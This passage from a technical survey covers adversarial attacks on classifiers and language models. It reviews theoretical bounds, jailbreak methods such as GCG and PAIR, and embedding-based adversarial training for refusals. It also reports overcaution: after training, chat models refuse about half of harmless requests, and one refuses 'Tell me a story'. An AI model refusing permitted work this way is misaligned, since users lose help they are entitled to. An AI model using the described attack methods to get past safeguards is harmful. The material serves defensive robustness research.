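where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate therefore only about doubles the distance. In 50,000 dimensions, both distances would be a tenth as large.

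The bound no longer applies if the classifier makes no errors, which is possible on this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that could only learn a stretched sphere as its boundary. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With one million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong in most of the 500 directions, which an attacker could exploit. More data fixed the problem with the number of dimensions unchanged, much as it improved Prach and Lampert's certified image classifiers.

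The number of dimensions did matter when Gilmer and colleagues varied it. When they trained the first kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, although it might have missed some.

### A bound for replaced tokens

Text has no spheres, but Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that a similar result holds for inputs made of separate parts. They measure distance by the number of positions where two inputs differ, known as the Hamming distance. For texts of equal length, this is the number of replaced tokens. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, each drawn independently of the others, and the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of such texts. Then the share of texts within $b$ replacements of an error is at least

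$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu}$$

Setting this to one half and solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \sqrt{n \ln(2/\mu)}$$

The table shows how many replacements are enough to reach an error from half of all texts.

| Tokens in the text | 1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 315 |

Longer texts need more replacements, but the share of tokens replaced falls from 23% for 100 tokens to 2.3% for 10,000. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 adds only eight replacements to a 100-token text. If the assumptions held for language, larger models could become far more accurate but only slightly harder to fool. The formula does not include vocabulary size.

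The assumption that tokens are independent is the main problem, because each word in real text depends heavily on those around it. In a language where every text is one word repeated 100 times, changing one text into another takes 100 replacements. If a classifier errs on 1% of these texts, none of the errors is within 23 replacements of a correctly classified text. Real language is somewhere between this extreme and independent words, and nobody knows how many replacements would separate correctly classified texts from errors.

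An attacker also doesn't have to stay within real language. The strings that GCG appends look like nonsense, and a classifier may err on them far more often than on ordinary text. The bound starts from the error rate on typical texts, so it doesn't account for these errors. For natural text, it may therefore be too optimistic about the classifier in this way and too pessimistic in another.

Another difficulty is that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody count a changed text as an error if the classifier's label is wrong for the new wording. Replacing 23 of 100 words could turn a positive review into a negative one that the classifier still labels positive. That would satisfy the theorem, but it would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the correct label has changed.

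### Finding the nearby error

The bound shows that errors exist nearby, but an attacker still has to find one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that a defender cannot in general rely on that search being too hard when the parts of the input are independent. They proved this by describing an attack whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

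The attack goes through the text one token at a time. At each position, it estimates the chance that the classifier would make an error if the remaining tokens were random. If some token would raise that chance by more than a set threshold, the attack inserts it. Otherwise it keeps the original token, unless that token would lower the chance of an error, in which case it picks one that would not. The attack requires the classifier's outputs, the correct labels and random tokens, but no gradients.

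Starting from an error rate of $\mu$, the attack reaches an error rate of $\rho$ with an average number of replacements of at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

For a 100-token text, a starting error of 1% and a target of 50%, this gives about 2,400 replacements, far more than the 100 tokens available. The number of replacements is smaller than the text's length only for texts of more than about 55,000 tokens, so the guarantee has no practical meaning for ordinary emails or reviews, even if the tokens were independent.

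The two formulas also depend on accuracy very differently. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the number of replacements that suffice in principle rises from 23 to 31, while the number this attack may need rises a hundredfold. Errors could therefore be harder to find in larger, more accurate models even if nearby errors are not much rarer, which is one possible reading of the Pythia results. But the second formula is a guarantee for one general-purpose method, and practical attacks, which use gradients, often need far fewer changes.

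### How structured data can escape the bounds

Images break the assumption of independence as badly as language does. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, derived a bound that takes this into account through one number, $U$. It measures how tightly the images of a class are packed together in the space of all possible pixel values. If they are spread evenly over the whole space, $U$ is 1, and it grows as they occupy less of it. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the space, the share of its images that are either misclassified or within a straight-line distance $\varepsilon$ of another label is at least

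$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This form includes a later correction to the published exponent. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. With $U$ equal to 1, the formula guarantees that, for every classifier, at least 99.999% of images are vulnerable at that distance.

But the guarantee disappears once $U$ exceeds about 150,000, and even a mild restriction on the images is enough to exceed that. If the images of a class used only half the range of each pixel value, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. Photographs are much more restricted, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The bound therefore cannot show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real photographs.

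Shafahi and colleagues mention other ways a classifier might still resist attack. It could refuse to label inputs that don't resemble any class, although an attacker could then force refusals. Adversarial examples might also be too hard to compute, even if they exist. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a bound for changes to a few pixels. It has the same form as the bound for replaced tokens and contains the same factor $U$.

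Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimensions matter when the content stays the same, using MNIST digits enlarged by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Classifiers with ordinary training became much more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, but they proved that the best possible classifier would not. When the image doubles in height and width, the straight-line distance needed to fool every classifier also doubles, so the change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained classifiers followed this prediction closely. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary classifiers therefore came from how they had learned, as the example of split weights suggests.

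A comparison between datasets supports the same conclusion. MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels have 3,136 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. In their terms, CIFAR-10 classes are more spread out, so $U$ is smaller and the limits on robustness are tighter.

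### The same pictures at higher resolution

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike real photographs at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reported a larger experiment with real detail in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026). They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, which kept the subject the same while the number of dimensions rose 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest. The pictures showed vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or scenes made by ten image generators. For the generated scenes, the task was to name the generator.

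They trained 192 networks, with four designs at each resolution. Each design had one version without a defence, one with adversarial training and two that cleaned the image first. They measured how large a change it took to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the result for the most robust network in each case as a typical change per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255.

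| Pictures | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Generated scenes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Higher resolution made the networks easier to fool in every row of the table, even though most of the networks had adversarial training. The total straight-line change needed to fool them still grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 from the smallest images to the largest. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if the networks had tolerated the same change per pixel at every size, as the best classifiers of enlarged digits do. Some of the smallest changes average less than one step in pixel value, so rounding to whole pixel values might undo part of them.

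One of the four designs helps separate the effect of the attacker's dimensions from that of the network's. It used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which resized every picture to 224×224 pixels before processing it. The network always received the same number of values, but the attacker could change more values in a higher-resolution picture. On the seed pictures, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version fell tenfold as resolution rose. That suggests the number of values the attacker controls matters, although sharper pictures may also lead a network to rely on finer and more fragile detail. The effect was largest for the generated scenes, where the clues that identify a generator are probably faint.

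Forcing a particular wrong label took somewhat larger changes than causing any error at all, but this gap shrank as resolution rose. With enough dimensions, an attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives by making only slightly larger changes.

These results are hard to explain with the theorems, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real image classes become more tightly packed as resolution rises. The estimated volume of each class shrank at least exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they put their estimates into the formula of Shafahi and colleagues, the guaranteed minimum share of vulnerable images was negative. Pal and colleagues had already proved that a robust classifier can exist if classes are tightly packed and well separated. The estimates confirm the tight packing, but nobody has a practical way to measure the separation. Malekzadeh Goradel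 and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of images or from the way neural networks process them.

A similar trend appears outside images and text. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examined neural networks that detect intrusions from measurements of computer traffic. Gradient attacks succeeded much more often with 123 measurements than with 12, although in some configurations success first fell between 12 and 30. The paper attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to spread small changes over many minor measurements. Adding measurements also changes what a detector can learn, so this comparison isolates the effect of input dimensions less cleanly than changing the resolution of one picture does.

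The number of input dimensions does not explain why larger image classifiers are more robust, because the CIFAR-10 experiments changed the networks but kept each image at 3,072 numbers. The comparison is less simple for language models, because a larger model receives the same tokens as a smaller one but usually turns each into a longer embedding.

### Attacking one model through tokens and embeddings

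In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tested the dimension explanation by attacking the same language models in two ways, changing embeddings and replacing tokens. Because only the attacker's access differs, this compares continuous and discrete inputs more directly than any comparison between an image classifier and a text classifier.

In the first attack, the attacker controls the embeddings of $a$ tokens in the prompt and tries to make the model continue with a chosen sequence of $t$ tokens. The attacker adjusts the embeddings with gradient steps, as in an attack on pixels. The target sequences were random, so the model's knowledge of language was little help in producing them. Fort found that the longest sequence the attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of embeddings:

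$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

In some cases, the attacker dictated up to 1,000 tokens in a row.

Counting bits suggests why the relationship is linear. An embedding has $d$ numbers, and if the computer stores each with $p$ bits, the attacker controls $a\,d\,p$ bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so a sequence of $t$ tokens takes $t \log_2 V$. Now suppose the attacker needs a fixed number $\chi$ of input bits for every output bit. The longest sequence then satisfies

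$$a\,d\,p = \chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V$$

Solving for $t_{\max}$ gives the linear law, with

$$\kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}, \qquad \chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

The ratio $\chi$ measures resistance to attack, since a higher value means the attacker needs more input for the same control. It cannot be below 1 for arbitrary targets, because each input produces only one continuation, so there must be at least as many inputs as targets.

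The smallest Pythia model in the test has 70 million parameters and embeddings of 512 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one embedding holds 8,192 bits. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so changing one embedding could control at most 525 output tokens. Fort measured about 24, and the ratio of the two, $\chi$, is about 22.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens per embedding ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
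|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | about 24 | about 22 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | about 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | less than 128 | more than 20 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | about 43 | 49 |

Fort describes $\chi$ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25 across models that differ in size by a factor of up to 100. That range is fairly narrow, but Phi-1, a Microsoft model trained mainly on code, is well outside it. Phi-1 has embeddings of the same length as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and nearly as many parameters, yet an attacker gets only a third as much control from each embedding. The obvious difference is its training. Random targets may be especially unlikely for a model that has mostly seen code, though the experiment did not test this.

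In the Pythia models, $\kappa$ doesn't follow embedding length exactly either. From the smallest model to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, embeddings became four times as long and $\kappa$ rose more than fivefold. Between that model and the largest, embeddings grew by a quarter but $\kappa$ fell. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, since Fort gives $\kappa$ for the 1.4-billion-parameter model as 128.4 in one place and about 119 in another.

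### One bit through a token

In the second attack, Fort replaced tokens. The attacker now controls only $\log_2 V$ bits per position, the same number that it takes to specify one output token. The bits cancel, and the law becomes

$$t_{\max} = \frac{a}{\chi}$$

Even a perfect attacker, with a $\chi$ of 1, could control only one random output token for each token replaced. The embedding attack on the smallest Pythia model gave a $\chi$ of 22, so the predicted rate is 0.046 output tokens per replaced token. Fort measured between 0.085 and 0.12. At 0.12, the attacker has to replace about eight tokens to control one, whereas changing a single embedding controls about 24.

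Replacing tokens therefore worked about twice as well as predicted, or slightly better. Fort treats this as rough agreement, which seems fair given that the two attacks differ in strength by a factor of 200 or more. This evidence suggests that a bit of input gives an attacker similar control in tokens or in embeddings, and that the attack on embeddings is stronger mainly because it has 525 times as many bits. If so, the discreteness of tokens protects a model mostly by leaving the attacker few options.

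However, the calculation depends on how many bits are counted as usable. Fort counts all 16 bits of each number in an embedding, but the last few bits change the number so little that they can hardly affect the output. If only six to nine bits mattered, the two attacks would have the same $\chi$. Because the number of usable bits is an assumption, the comparison does not show whether tokens are slightly easier to exploit per bit.

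The search for tokens was also weaker than the search for embeddings, because Fort chose replacements greedily, while the embedding attack could follow the gradient. A better search might raise the measured 0.12, though never above 1 for random targets. His results are lower bounds on the attacker's control, and the true difference between attacking tokens and attacking embeddings may be smaller.

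### What the bit count implies for larger models

If $\chi$ stays the same as models grow, an attacker who controls embeddings should get more control from each one in a larger model, because the embeddings are longer. An attacker who replaces tokens should get about the same control over a large model as over a small one, because all the Pythia models use nearly the same vocabulary.

This fits loosely with the finding that size did not consistently affect the robustness of undefended text classifiers, but it does not explain why size clearly helped on film reviews. Fort's models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and $\chi$ varied by about half even within the claimed range. That variation could easily hide a modest effect of size on robustness.

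In newer models too, an embedding can hold much more than it normally does. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised input vectors so that a language model would reproduce a given text from them. A single vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens, and the number of tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as in Fort's law. With Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors were enough to reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

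At 16 bits per number, that is only about four input bits per output bit, far fewer than Fort found. But a language model can partly predict these texts, so each token needed less information than a random one. If the model's predictions left only four bits of uncertainty per token, the ratio would be about 18, close to Fort's figures. The paper also points out that embeddings have grown longer across the Llama models while each still represents one token. The unused capacity therefore grows with the model, but only someone who can submit vectors directly can exploit it. Ordinary users normally cannot, except through routes such as the images some language models accept.

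Fort also placed no limit on how far the embeddings could move, which makes his attack unlike the usual image attack. Zaremba and colleagues showed how much this can matter with their unlimited soft tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), the conference version of the work, presents the laws as upper bounds on how susceptible a model is.

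Applying the same count to CIFAR-10 shows that the number of input bits does not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. Within the usual budget, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings, which gives the attacker about 12,600 bits. Choosing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so the attacker has about 3,800 input bits for each output bit. That is more than 75 times the ratio for Phi-1, the most resistant language model in the table. Yet the best adversarially trained classifier labels 75% of the images correctly under attack, because its training has made most of those small changes harmless. A classifier with ordinary training gives the attacker the same number of bits and can have no robust accuracy.

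The text experiments also gave attackers more bits than Fort's ratio requires. A string of ten tokens carries about 156 bits, and flipping a two-way label takes only one. Such a string should therefore nearly always work, but ten steps of GCG fooled the largest Pythia classifier on less than 20% of film reviews, partly because the search was short. Fort's ratio also comes from forcing random continuations on a model that predicts text, and it may not apply to a classifier that has learned to use the whole review. Another version of the dimension explanation counts only the directions in which a model's hidden activations vary, and training can change that number even when the input size stays the same.

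## Adversarial training on continuous word representations

A defender can treat a language model's embeddings like pixels, shifting them during training in the direction that most degrades the model's responses and teaching it to respond correctly anyway. This avoids the slow search for adversarial tokens. But ordinary attackers can submit only text, so the training is useful only if it also protects against text attacks.

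### The procedure and its cost

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained chat models this way to refuse harmful requests. Their attack adds a small vector to the embedding of each token in a request and adjusts these vectors with ten steps of projected gradient descent to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. Each added vector can be at most 5% to 10% as long as an average token embedding. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse the perturbed request and less likely to give the harmful answer. One version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Latent adversarial training works the same way but perturbs the vectors in a hidden layer.

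An earlier method, R2D2, trains on token strings found by GCG. Each string takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, while the embedding attack takes ten of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total. Xhonneux and colleagues put the difference over a whole training run at a factor of 299.

The saving in GPU time seems to be much smaller than the count of passes suggests. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) lists 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two GPUs of the same type for embedding training, which is about a tenth of the GPU time. Counting passes probably exaggerates the difference because the token search consists almost entirely of forward passes, which take less compute than backward ones.

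Even continuous attacks use much of the training compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step attack accounts for about two thirds of the compute in latent adversarial training. The paper's method runs the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trains only a small added component. This cut compute per step by 29.6% on average but made the model somewhat less robust.

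### Why images and text might respond differently

Adversarial training seems to affect image classifiers differently from text encoders such as BERT, which turn a whole text into vectors for tasks like classification. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) cite results in which it lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points but raises that of encoders on AG News by about one point. Robust accuracy rises by about 40 points on CIFAR-10 and about 10 on AG News.

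They explain this with intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe a set of points. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, a layer may represent each text with hundreds of numbers that could be described with far fewer variables.

To estimate the intrinsic dimension $I$ of a layer, Altinisik and colleagues divide each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. The chance that this ratio exceeds $m$ is $m^{-I}$. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points, but in ten dimensions this happens for only about one in a thousand. The researchers then divide $I$ by the number of values in the layer so that layers of different sizes are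 comparable.

The surface on which the data lie is called a manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example stays close to it and resembles an input that might really occur, while an off-manifold example leaves it. To measure this, Altinisik and colleagues find the $k$ directions in which a layer's vectors vary most, collect them in a matrix $U_k$, and calculate the part of an attacked vector $h$ that these directions cannot reproduce:

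$$e(h) = h - U_k U_k^{\top} h$$

If $e(h)$ is longer than a set threshold, the example is off-manifold at that layer.

When the intrinsic dimension is low, more directions lead off the manifold. If vectors of 768 numbers vary in only 20 directions, a random change has about 97% of its squared length outside those directions. If they vary in 400 directions, about 48% is outside. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) also attribute off-manifold attacks to the gap between the ambient dimension (here 768) and the intrinsic dimension. They describe these attacks as imperceptible and on-manifold attacks as perceptible.

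The rest of the explanation is a conjecture from earlier work. Training with on-manifold examples should improve accuracy, because they act like extra realistic data. Training with off-manifold examples should improve robustness, because it teaches the model how to behave where it had no data.

The measurements mostly fit this explanation. In BERT and RoBERTa, normalised intrinsic dimension starts high and falls in later layers, while attacked texts move further off the manifold. The reverse happens in three image classifiers and in three decoders (language models that generate text one token at a time). If the explanation is right, the difference depends on the type of network, because decoders process text but behave like image classifiers.

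However, Altinisik and colleagues also attacked the models differently, using word swaps on the encoders, GCG on the decoders and pixel changes on the image classifiers. Swapping in a similar word keeps a text fairly realistic, while GCG produces nonsense, so the choice of attack may partly explain why the examples differ in how far they leave the manifold. It cannot explain the difference in intrinsic dimension, because they measured that on ordinary data.

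Another, simpler reason for the smaller gain in text may be that the encoders are trained on shifted embeddings but tested on word swaps, while image classifiers are trained and tested on the same kind of pixel change. Undefended image classifiers also have more room to improve, because their accuracy under attack starts near zero, while BERT's starts at 34.2% on AG News.

### Perturbing the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension

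Altinisik and colleagues used their explanation to design a training method called SMAAT. It finds the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension and perturbs the vectors there. In BERT and RoBERTa that is the last layer, so computing the perturbations requires gradients only for the final classifier. The table compares SMAAT with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. Accuracy under attack is averaged over three word-swap attacks.

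| Model and task | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: first layer | Clean: last layer | Attacked: ordinary training | Attacked: first layer | Attacked: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
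| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

Perturbing the last layer gave much more robustness, as the explanation predicts. Perturbing the first layer improved clean accuracy on AG News and IMDB but reduced it on Yelp, so text encoders do not always gain accuracy. First-layer training also improved robustness by anywhere from 3 to 25 points, so the 10-point gain in the original comparison is only one of many possible values.

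Training only at the last layer did little for a vision transformer or Llama 2, which also fits the explanation. He et al. similarly found that defending a late layer was generally ineffective in classifiers built from large language models, and that defending early or middle layers worked better.

SMAAT's gains on encoders are surprisingly large for such a limited change. The earlier layers stay frozen, so a given text still produces the same vector, and training only moves the final classifier's boundary away from the training texts. The old boundary may have run needlessly close to many of those texts.

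The attacks may also have received less useful feedback. Word-swap attacks use the model's confidence to choose which words to change, so if the retrained classifier's confidence hardly moves, an attack may miss swaps that would still work. The adversarial texts in AdvGLUE are fixed in advance and do not depend on feedback from the model under test. On these texts, SMAAT raised BERT's accuracy only from 39.5% to 45.1% and RoBERTa's from 27.5% to 39.6%. The tasks also differ, so this comparison cannot establish whether poorer feedback weakened the attacks.

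SMAAT also helped in other uses of encoders, though unevenly. In filters that detect harmful requests, GCG strings of 20 tokens reduced RoBERTa's detection rate to 0.3% on one dataset, and SMAAT raised it to 96.8%. On the same dataset, BERT's rate rose only from 26.4% to 51.6%. When attackers planted 50 adversarial passages in a search system, SMAAT raised the share of searches with none of them in the top ten results from 26.1% to 85.7%.

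Altinisik and colleagues report that SMAAT trains about three times as fast as standard adversarial training, using 25–33% of the GPU time. The abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, instead describes a 25–33% reduction in GPU time. Training three times as fast would take about a third of the GPU time, which matches the first description.

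*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) points out that reducing the number of dimensions does not make classifiers as robust in practice as the theory suggests. Low intrinsic dimension may therefore help in choosing where to train, but it may not be why the training works.

### Does the protection carry over to real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested embedding training on five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It made all of them more robust on average to GCG and two attacks that produce more natural prompts. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not make the one model they checked more robust, so the perturbations seem to matter.

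They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, all from versions of one 2-billion-parameter model. They did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more.

Dékány and colleagues extended the test to 32 billion parameters. They used 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request. The "any attack" columns give the share of requests for which at least one of seven approaches worked, including simply asking. Each pair of columns shows results before and after embedding training.

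| Model | GCG: before | GCG: after | PAIR: before | PAIR: after | Any attack: before | Any attack: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 85.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 55.0% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 47.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 70.0% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 70.0% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% | 100% | 82.5% |

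Adversarial training on continuous word representations protected models of every size against GCG, but protected them much less against rewording. There is no clear trend with size, although one could easily be missed with only four models from three families.

Some of the protection comes from refusing more requests of every kind. On a test of 250 harmless requests, these models complied with 98% to 99% before adversarial training and only 42% to 52% afterwards. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by at most three points, so someone who looked only at exam scores would see little harm from the training.

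Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models could also learn to respond to the grammar of the training requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Their own models showed the same sensitivity to phrasing, which may help explain why rewording a request works so well.

The measured success rates of these attacks vary a lot. For Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested the released models and got 42.5% and 7.5%, which reverses the ranking. They also had trouble reproducing a Llama 3 model trained with latent adversarial training. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests to the released model and 67.5% of requests to their reproduction.

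Dékány and colleagues got better results by rewording some training requests before perturbing their embeddings. This cut the "any attack" rate to between 7.5% and 25.0% across the four models, and the largest model had the lowest rate. These models still refused many harmless requests. Tamber and colleagues likewise found that combining embedding perturbations with several kinds of text attack protected search and reward models better than any single method. Perturbing embeddings alone gave little protection against inserted text.

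There is also some theory on why the protection carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) relates protection against text attacks to the size of the embedding perturbations used in training. For attacks that append tokens, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result that training on strings of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones.

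### Are continuous attacks always harder to resist?

Most perturbed vectors match no real text, which might suggest that a continuous attack is always stronger than a token attack. That is true if the attacker's continuous options include every token change. Writing $A_{\text{text}}$ and $A_{\text{cont}}$ for the two sets of allowed inputs,

$$A_{\text{text}} \subseteq A_{\text{cont}} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x' \in A_{\text{text}}} L(\theta, x', y) \le \max_{x' \in A_{\text{cont}}} L(\theta, x', y)$$

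The unlimited soft tokens that Zaremba and colleagues tested meet this condition, because an attacker could always choose the embeddings of real tokens. A model that resisted every such attack would also resist every string of the same length in the same position.

The small perturbations used in training will rarely turn one token's embedding into another's. Two embeddings of equal length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $r\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so their similarity must be at least 0.995 for them to lie within $0.1r$ of each other. Chai and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.21 between "assignment" and its pieces, which puts them about $1.26r$ apart, more than twelve times that limit. The perturbations also never add tokens to the end of a prompt.

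The two attacks thus have different strengths, like changing every pixel slightly and changing a few pixels completely. A model could resist every small shift in its embeddings and still fail when someone rewords the request. Experiments show that embedding training gives some protection against GCG, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

Training on vectors that nobody can submit may also waste some of a model's capacity. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of embedding training meant to make Llama 3.1 8B ignore instructions hidden in documents. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on simple ready-made text attacks. In one version, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten cut attack success from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 45.2% to 25.9%.

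That test used only ready-made attacks, which the simpler training already handled well. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on text attacks found by search. It scored 2.3% on the same test, also slightly worse than 1.8%, even though such training greatly improved resistance to some attacks that adapt to the model. Embedding training might have helped against adaptive attacks too, but Chen and colleagues did not report that comparison.

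## Vision-language models attacked through images and through text

Comparing an image classifier with a language model mixes the effect of input type with the effects of size, training and task. A vision-language model removes much of that problem, because an attacker can change either the image or the text while the model stays the same. The comparison is still imperfect because images and text enter the model through different components, and researchers have to set separate limits on how far each may change.

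### Hateful memes

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked several classifiers that detect hateful memes. Whether a meme is hateful depends on how its picture and caption work together. The classifiers labelled only 60% to 70% of the unaltered memes correctly, so the success rates below count only memes that a classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

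Each attack changed either the picture or the caption, but not both. The picture attacks used projected gradient descent, and the caption attacks added emojis, typos, odd fonts and random characters, or split words.

| What the attacker has | Success, picture changed | Success, caption changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the classifier | 98% | 25–30% |
| A similar classifier trained on the same memes | 44% | 16–19% |
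| No classifier for this task | 12–17% | 9–15% |

When attackers had full access to the classifiers, changing the picture worked more than three times as often as changing the caption, even though the classifiers relied heavily on the captions. The two attacks worked nearly equally often without that access, so the advantage of changing the picture seems to come mostly from having the gradient.

The caption attack was also weak. Its guided search, with full access to the model, flipped about as many labels as random edits made without access, although the random edits were heavy enough to wreck the caption and the search had to keep it readable. The search also never replaced one word with another, so a better search over words might have narrowed the gap.

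Attacking the image and the text together did more damage than attacking either alone. When the attacker had access only to a similar classifier, the combined attack fooled the most vulnerable design on 73% of the memes.

### Pictures, recordings and text in one embedding space

If pictures are easier to attack because their values vary almost continuously, sound recordings should be easy to attack too. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on pictures, recordings and texts. They used models that turn all three into vectors in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog, a bark and the word "dog" end up close together. The attacker alters one item so that its vector moves towards a chosen target, such as "elephant".

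The attack succeeds in the classification task if the model assigns the altered item to the target class, and in the search task if the item ranks first for a query about the target. The attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the class or query. An older attack aims at one phrasing, while the new attack aims at many likely ones. The figures for images are ranges across three models.

| Altered item | Task and dataset | Older attack | New attack |
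|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Classification, MSCOCO | 26% | 37% |
| Recording | Classification, XmediaNet | 100% | 100% |
| Picture | Classification, XmediaNet | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Text | Search, MSCOCO | 11% | 24% |
| Picture | Search, MSCOCO | 10–29% | 31–87% |
| Recording | Search, XmediaNet | 0.3% | 65% |
| Picture | Search, XmediaNet | 57–86% | 85–97% |

In classification, recordings were as easy to attack as pictures, which supports the explanation that continuous inputs are easier to attack. The evidence from the search task is less clear, because the older attack almost never worked on recordings there. A continuous input did not help when the attack had the wrong objective.

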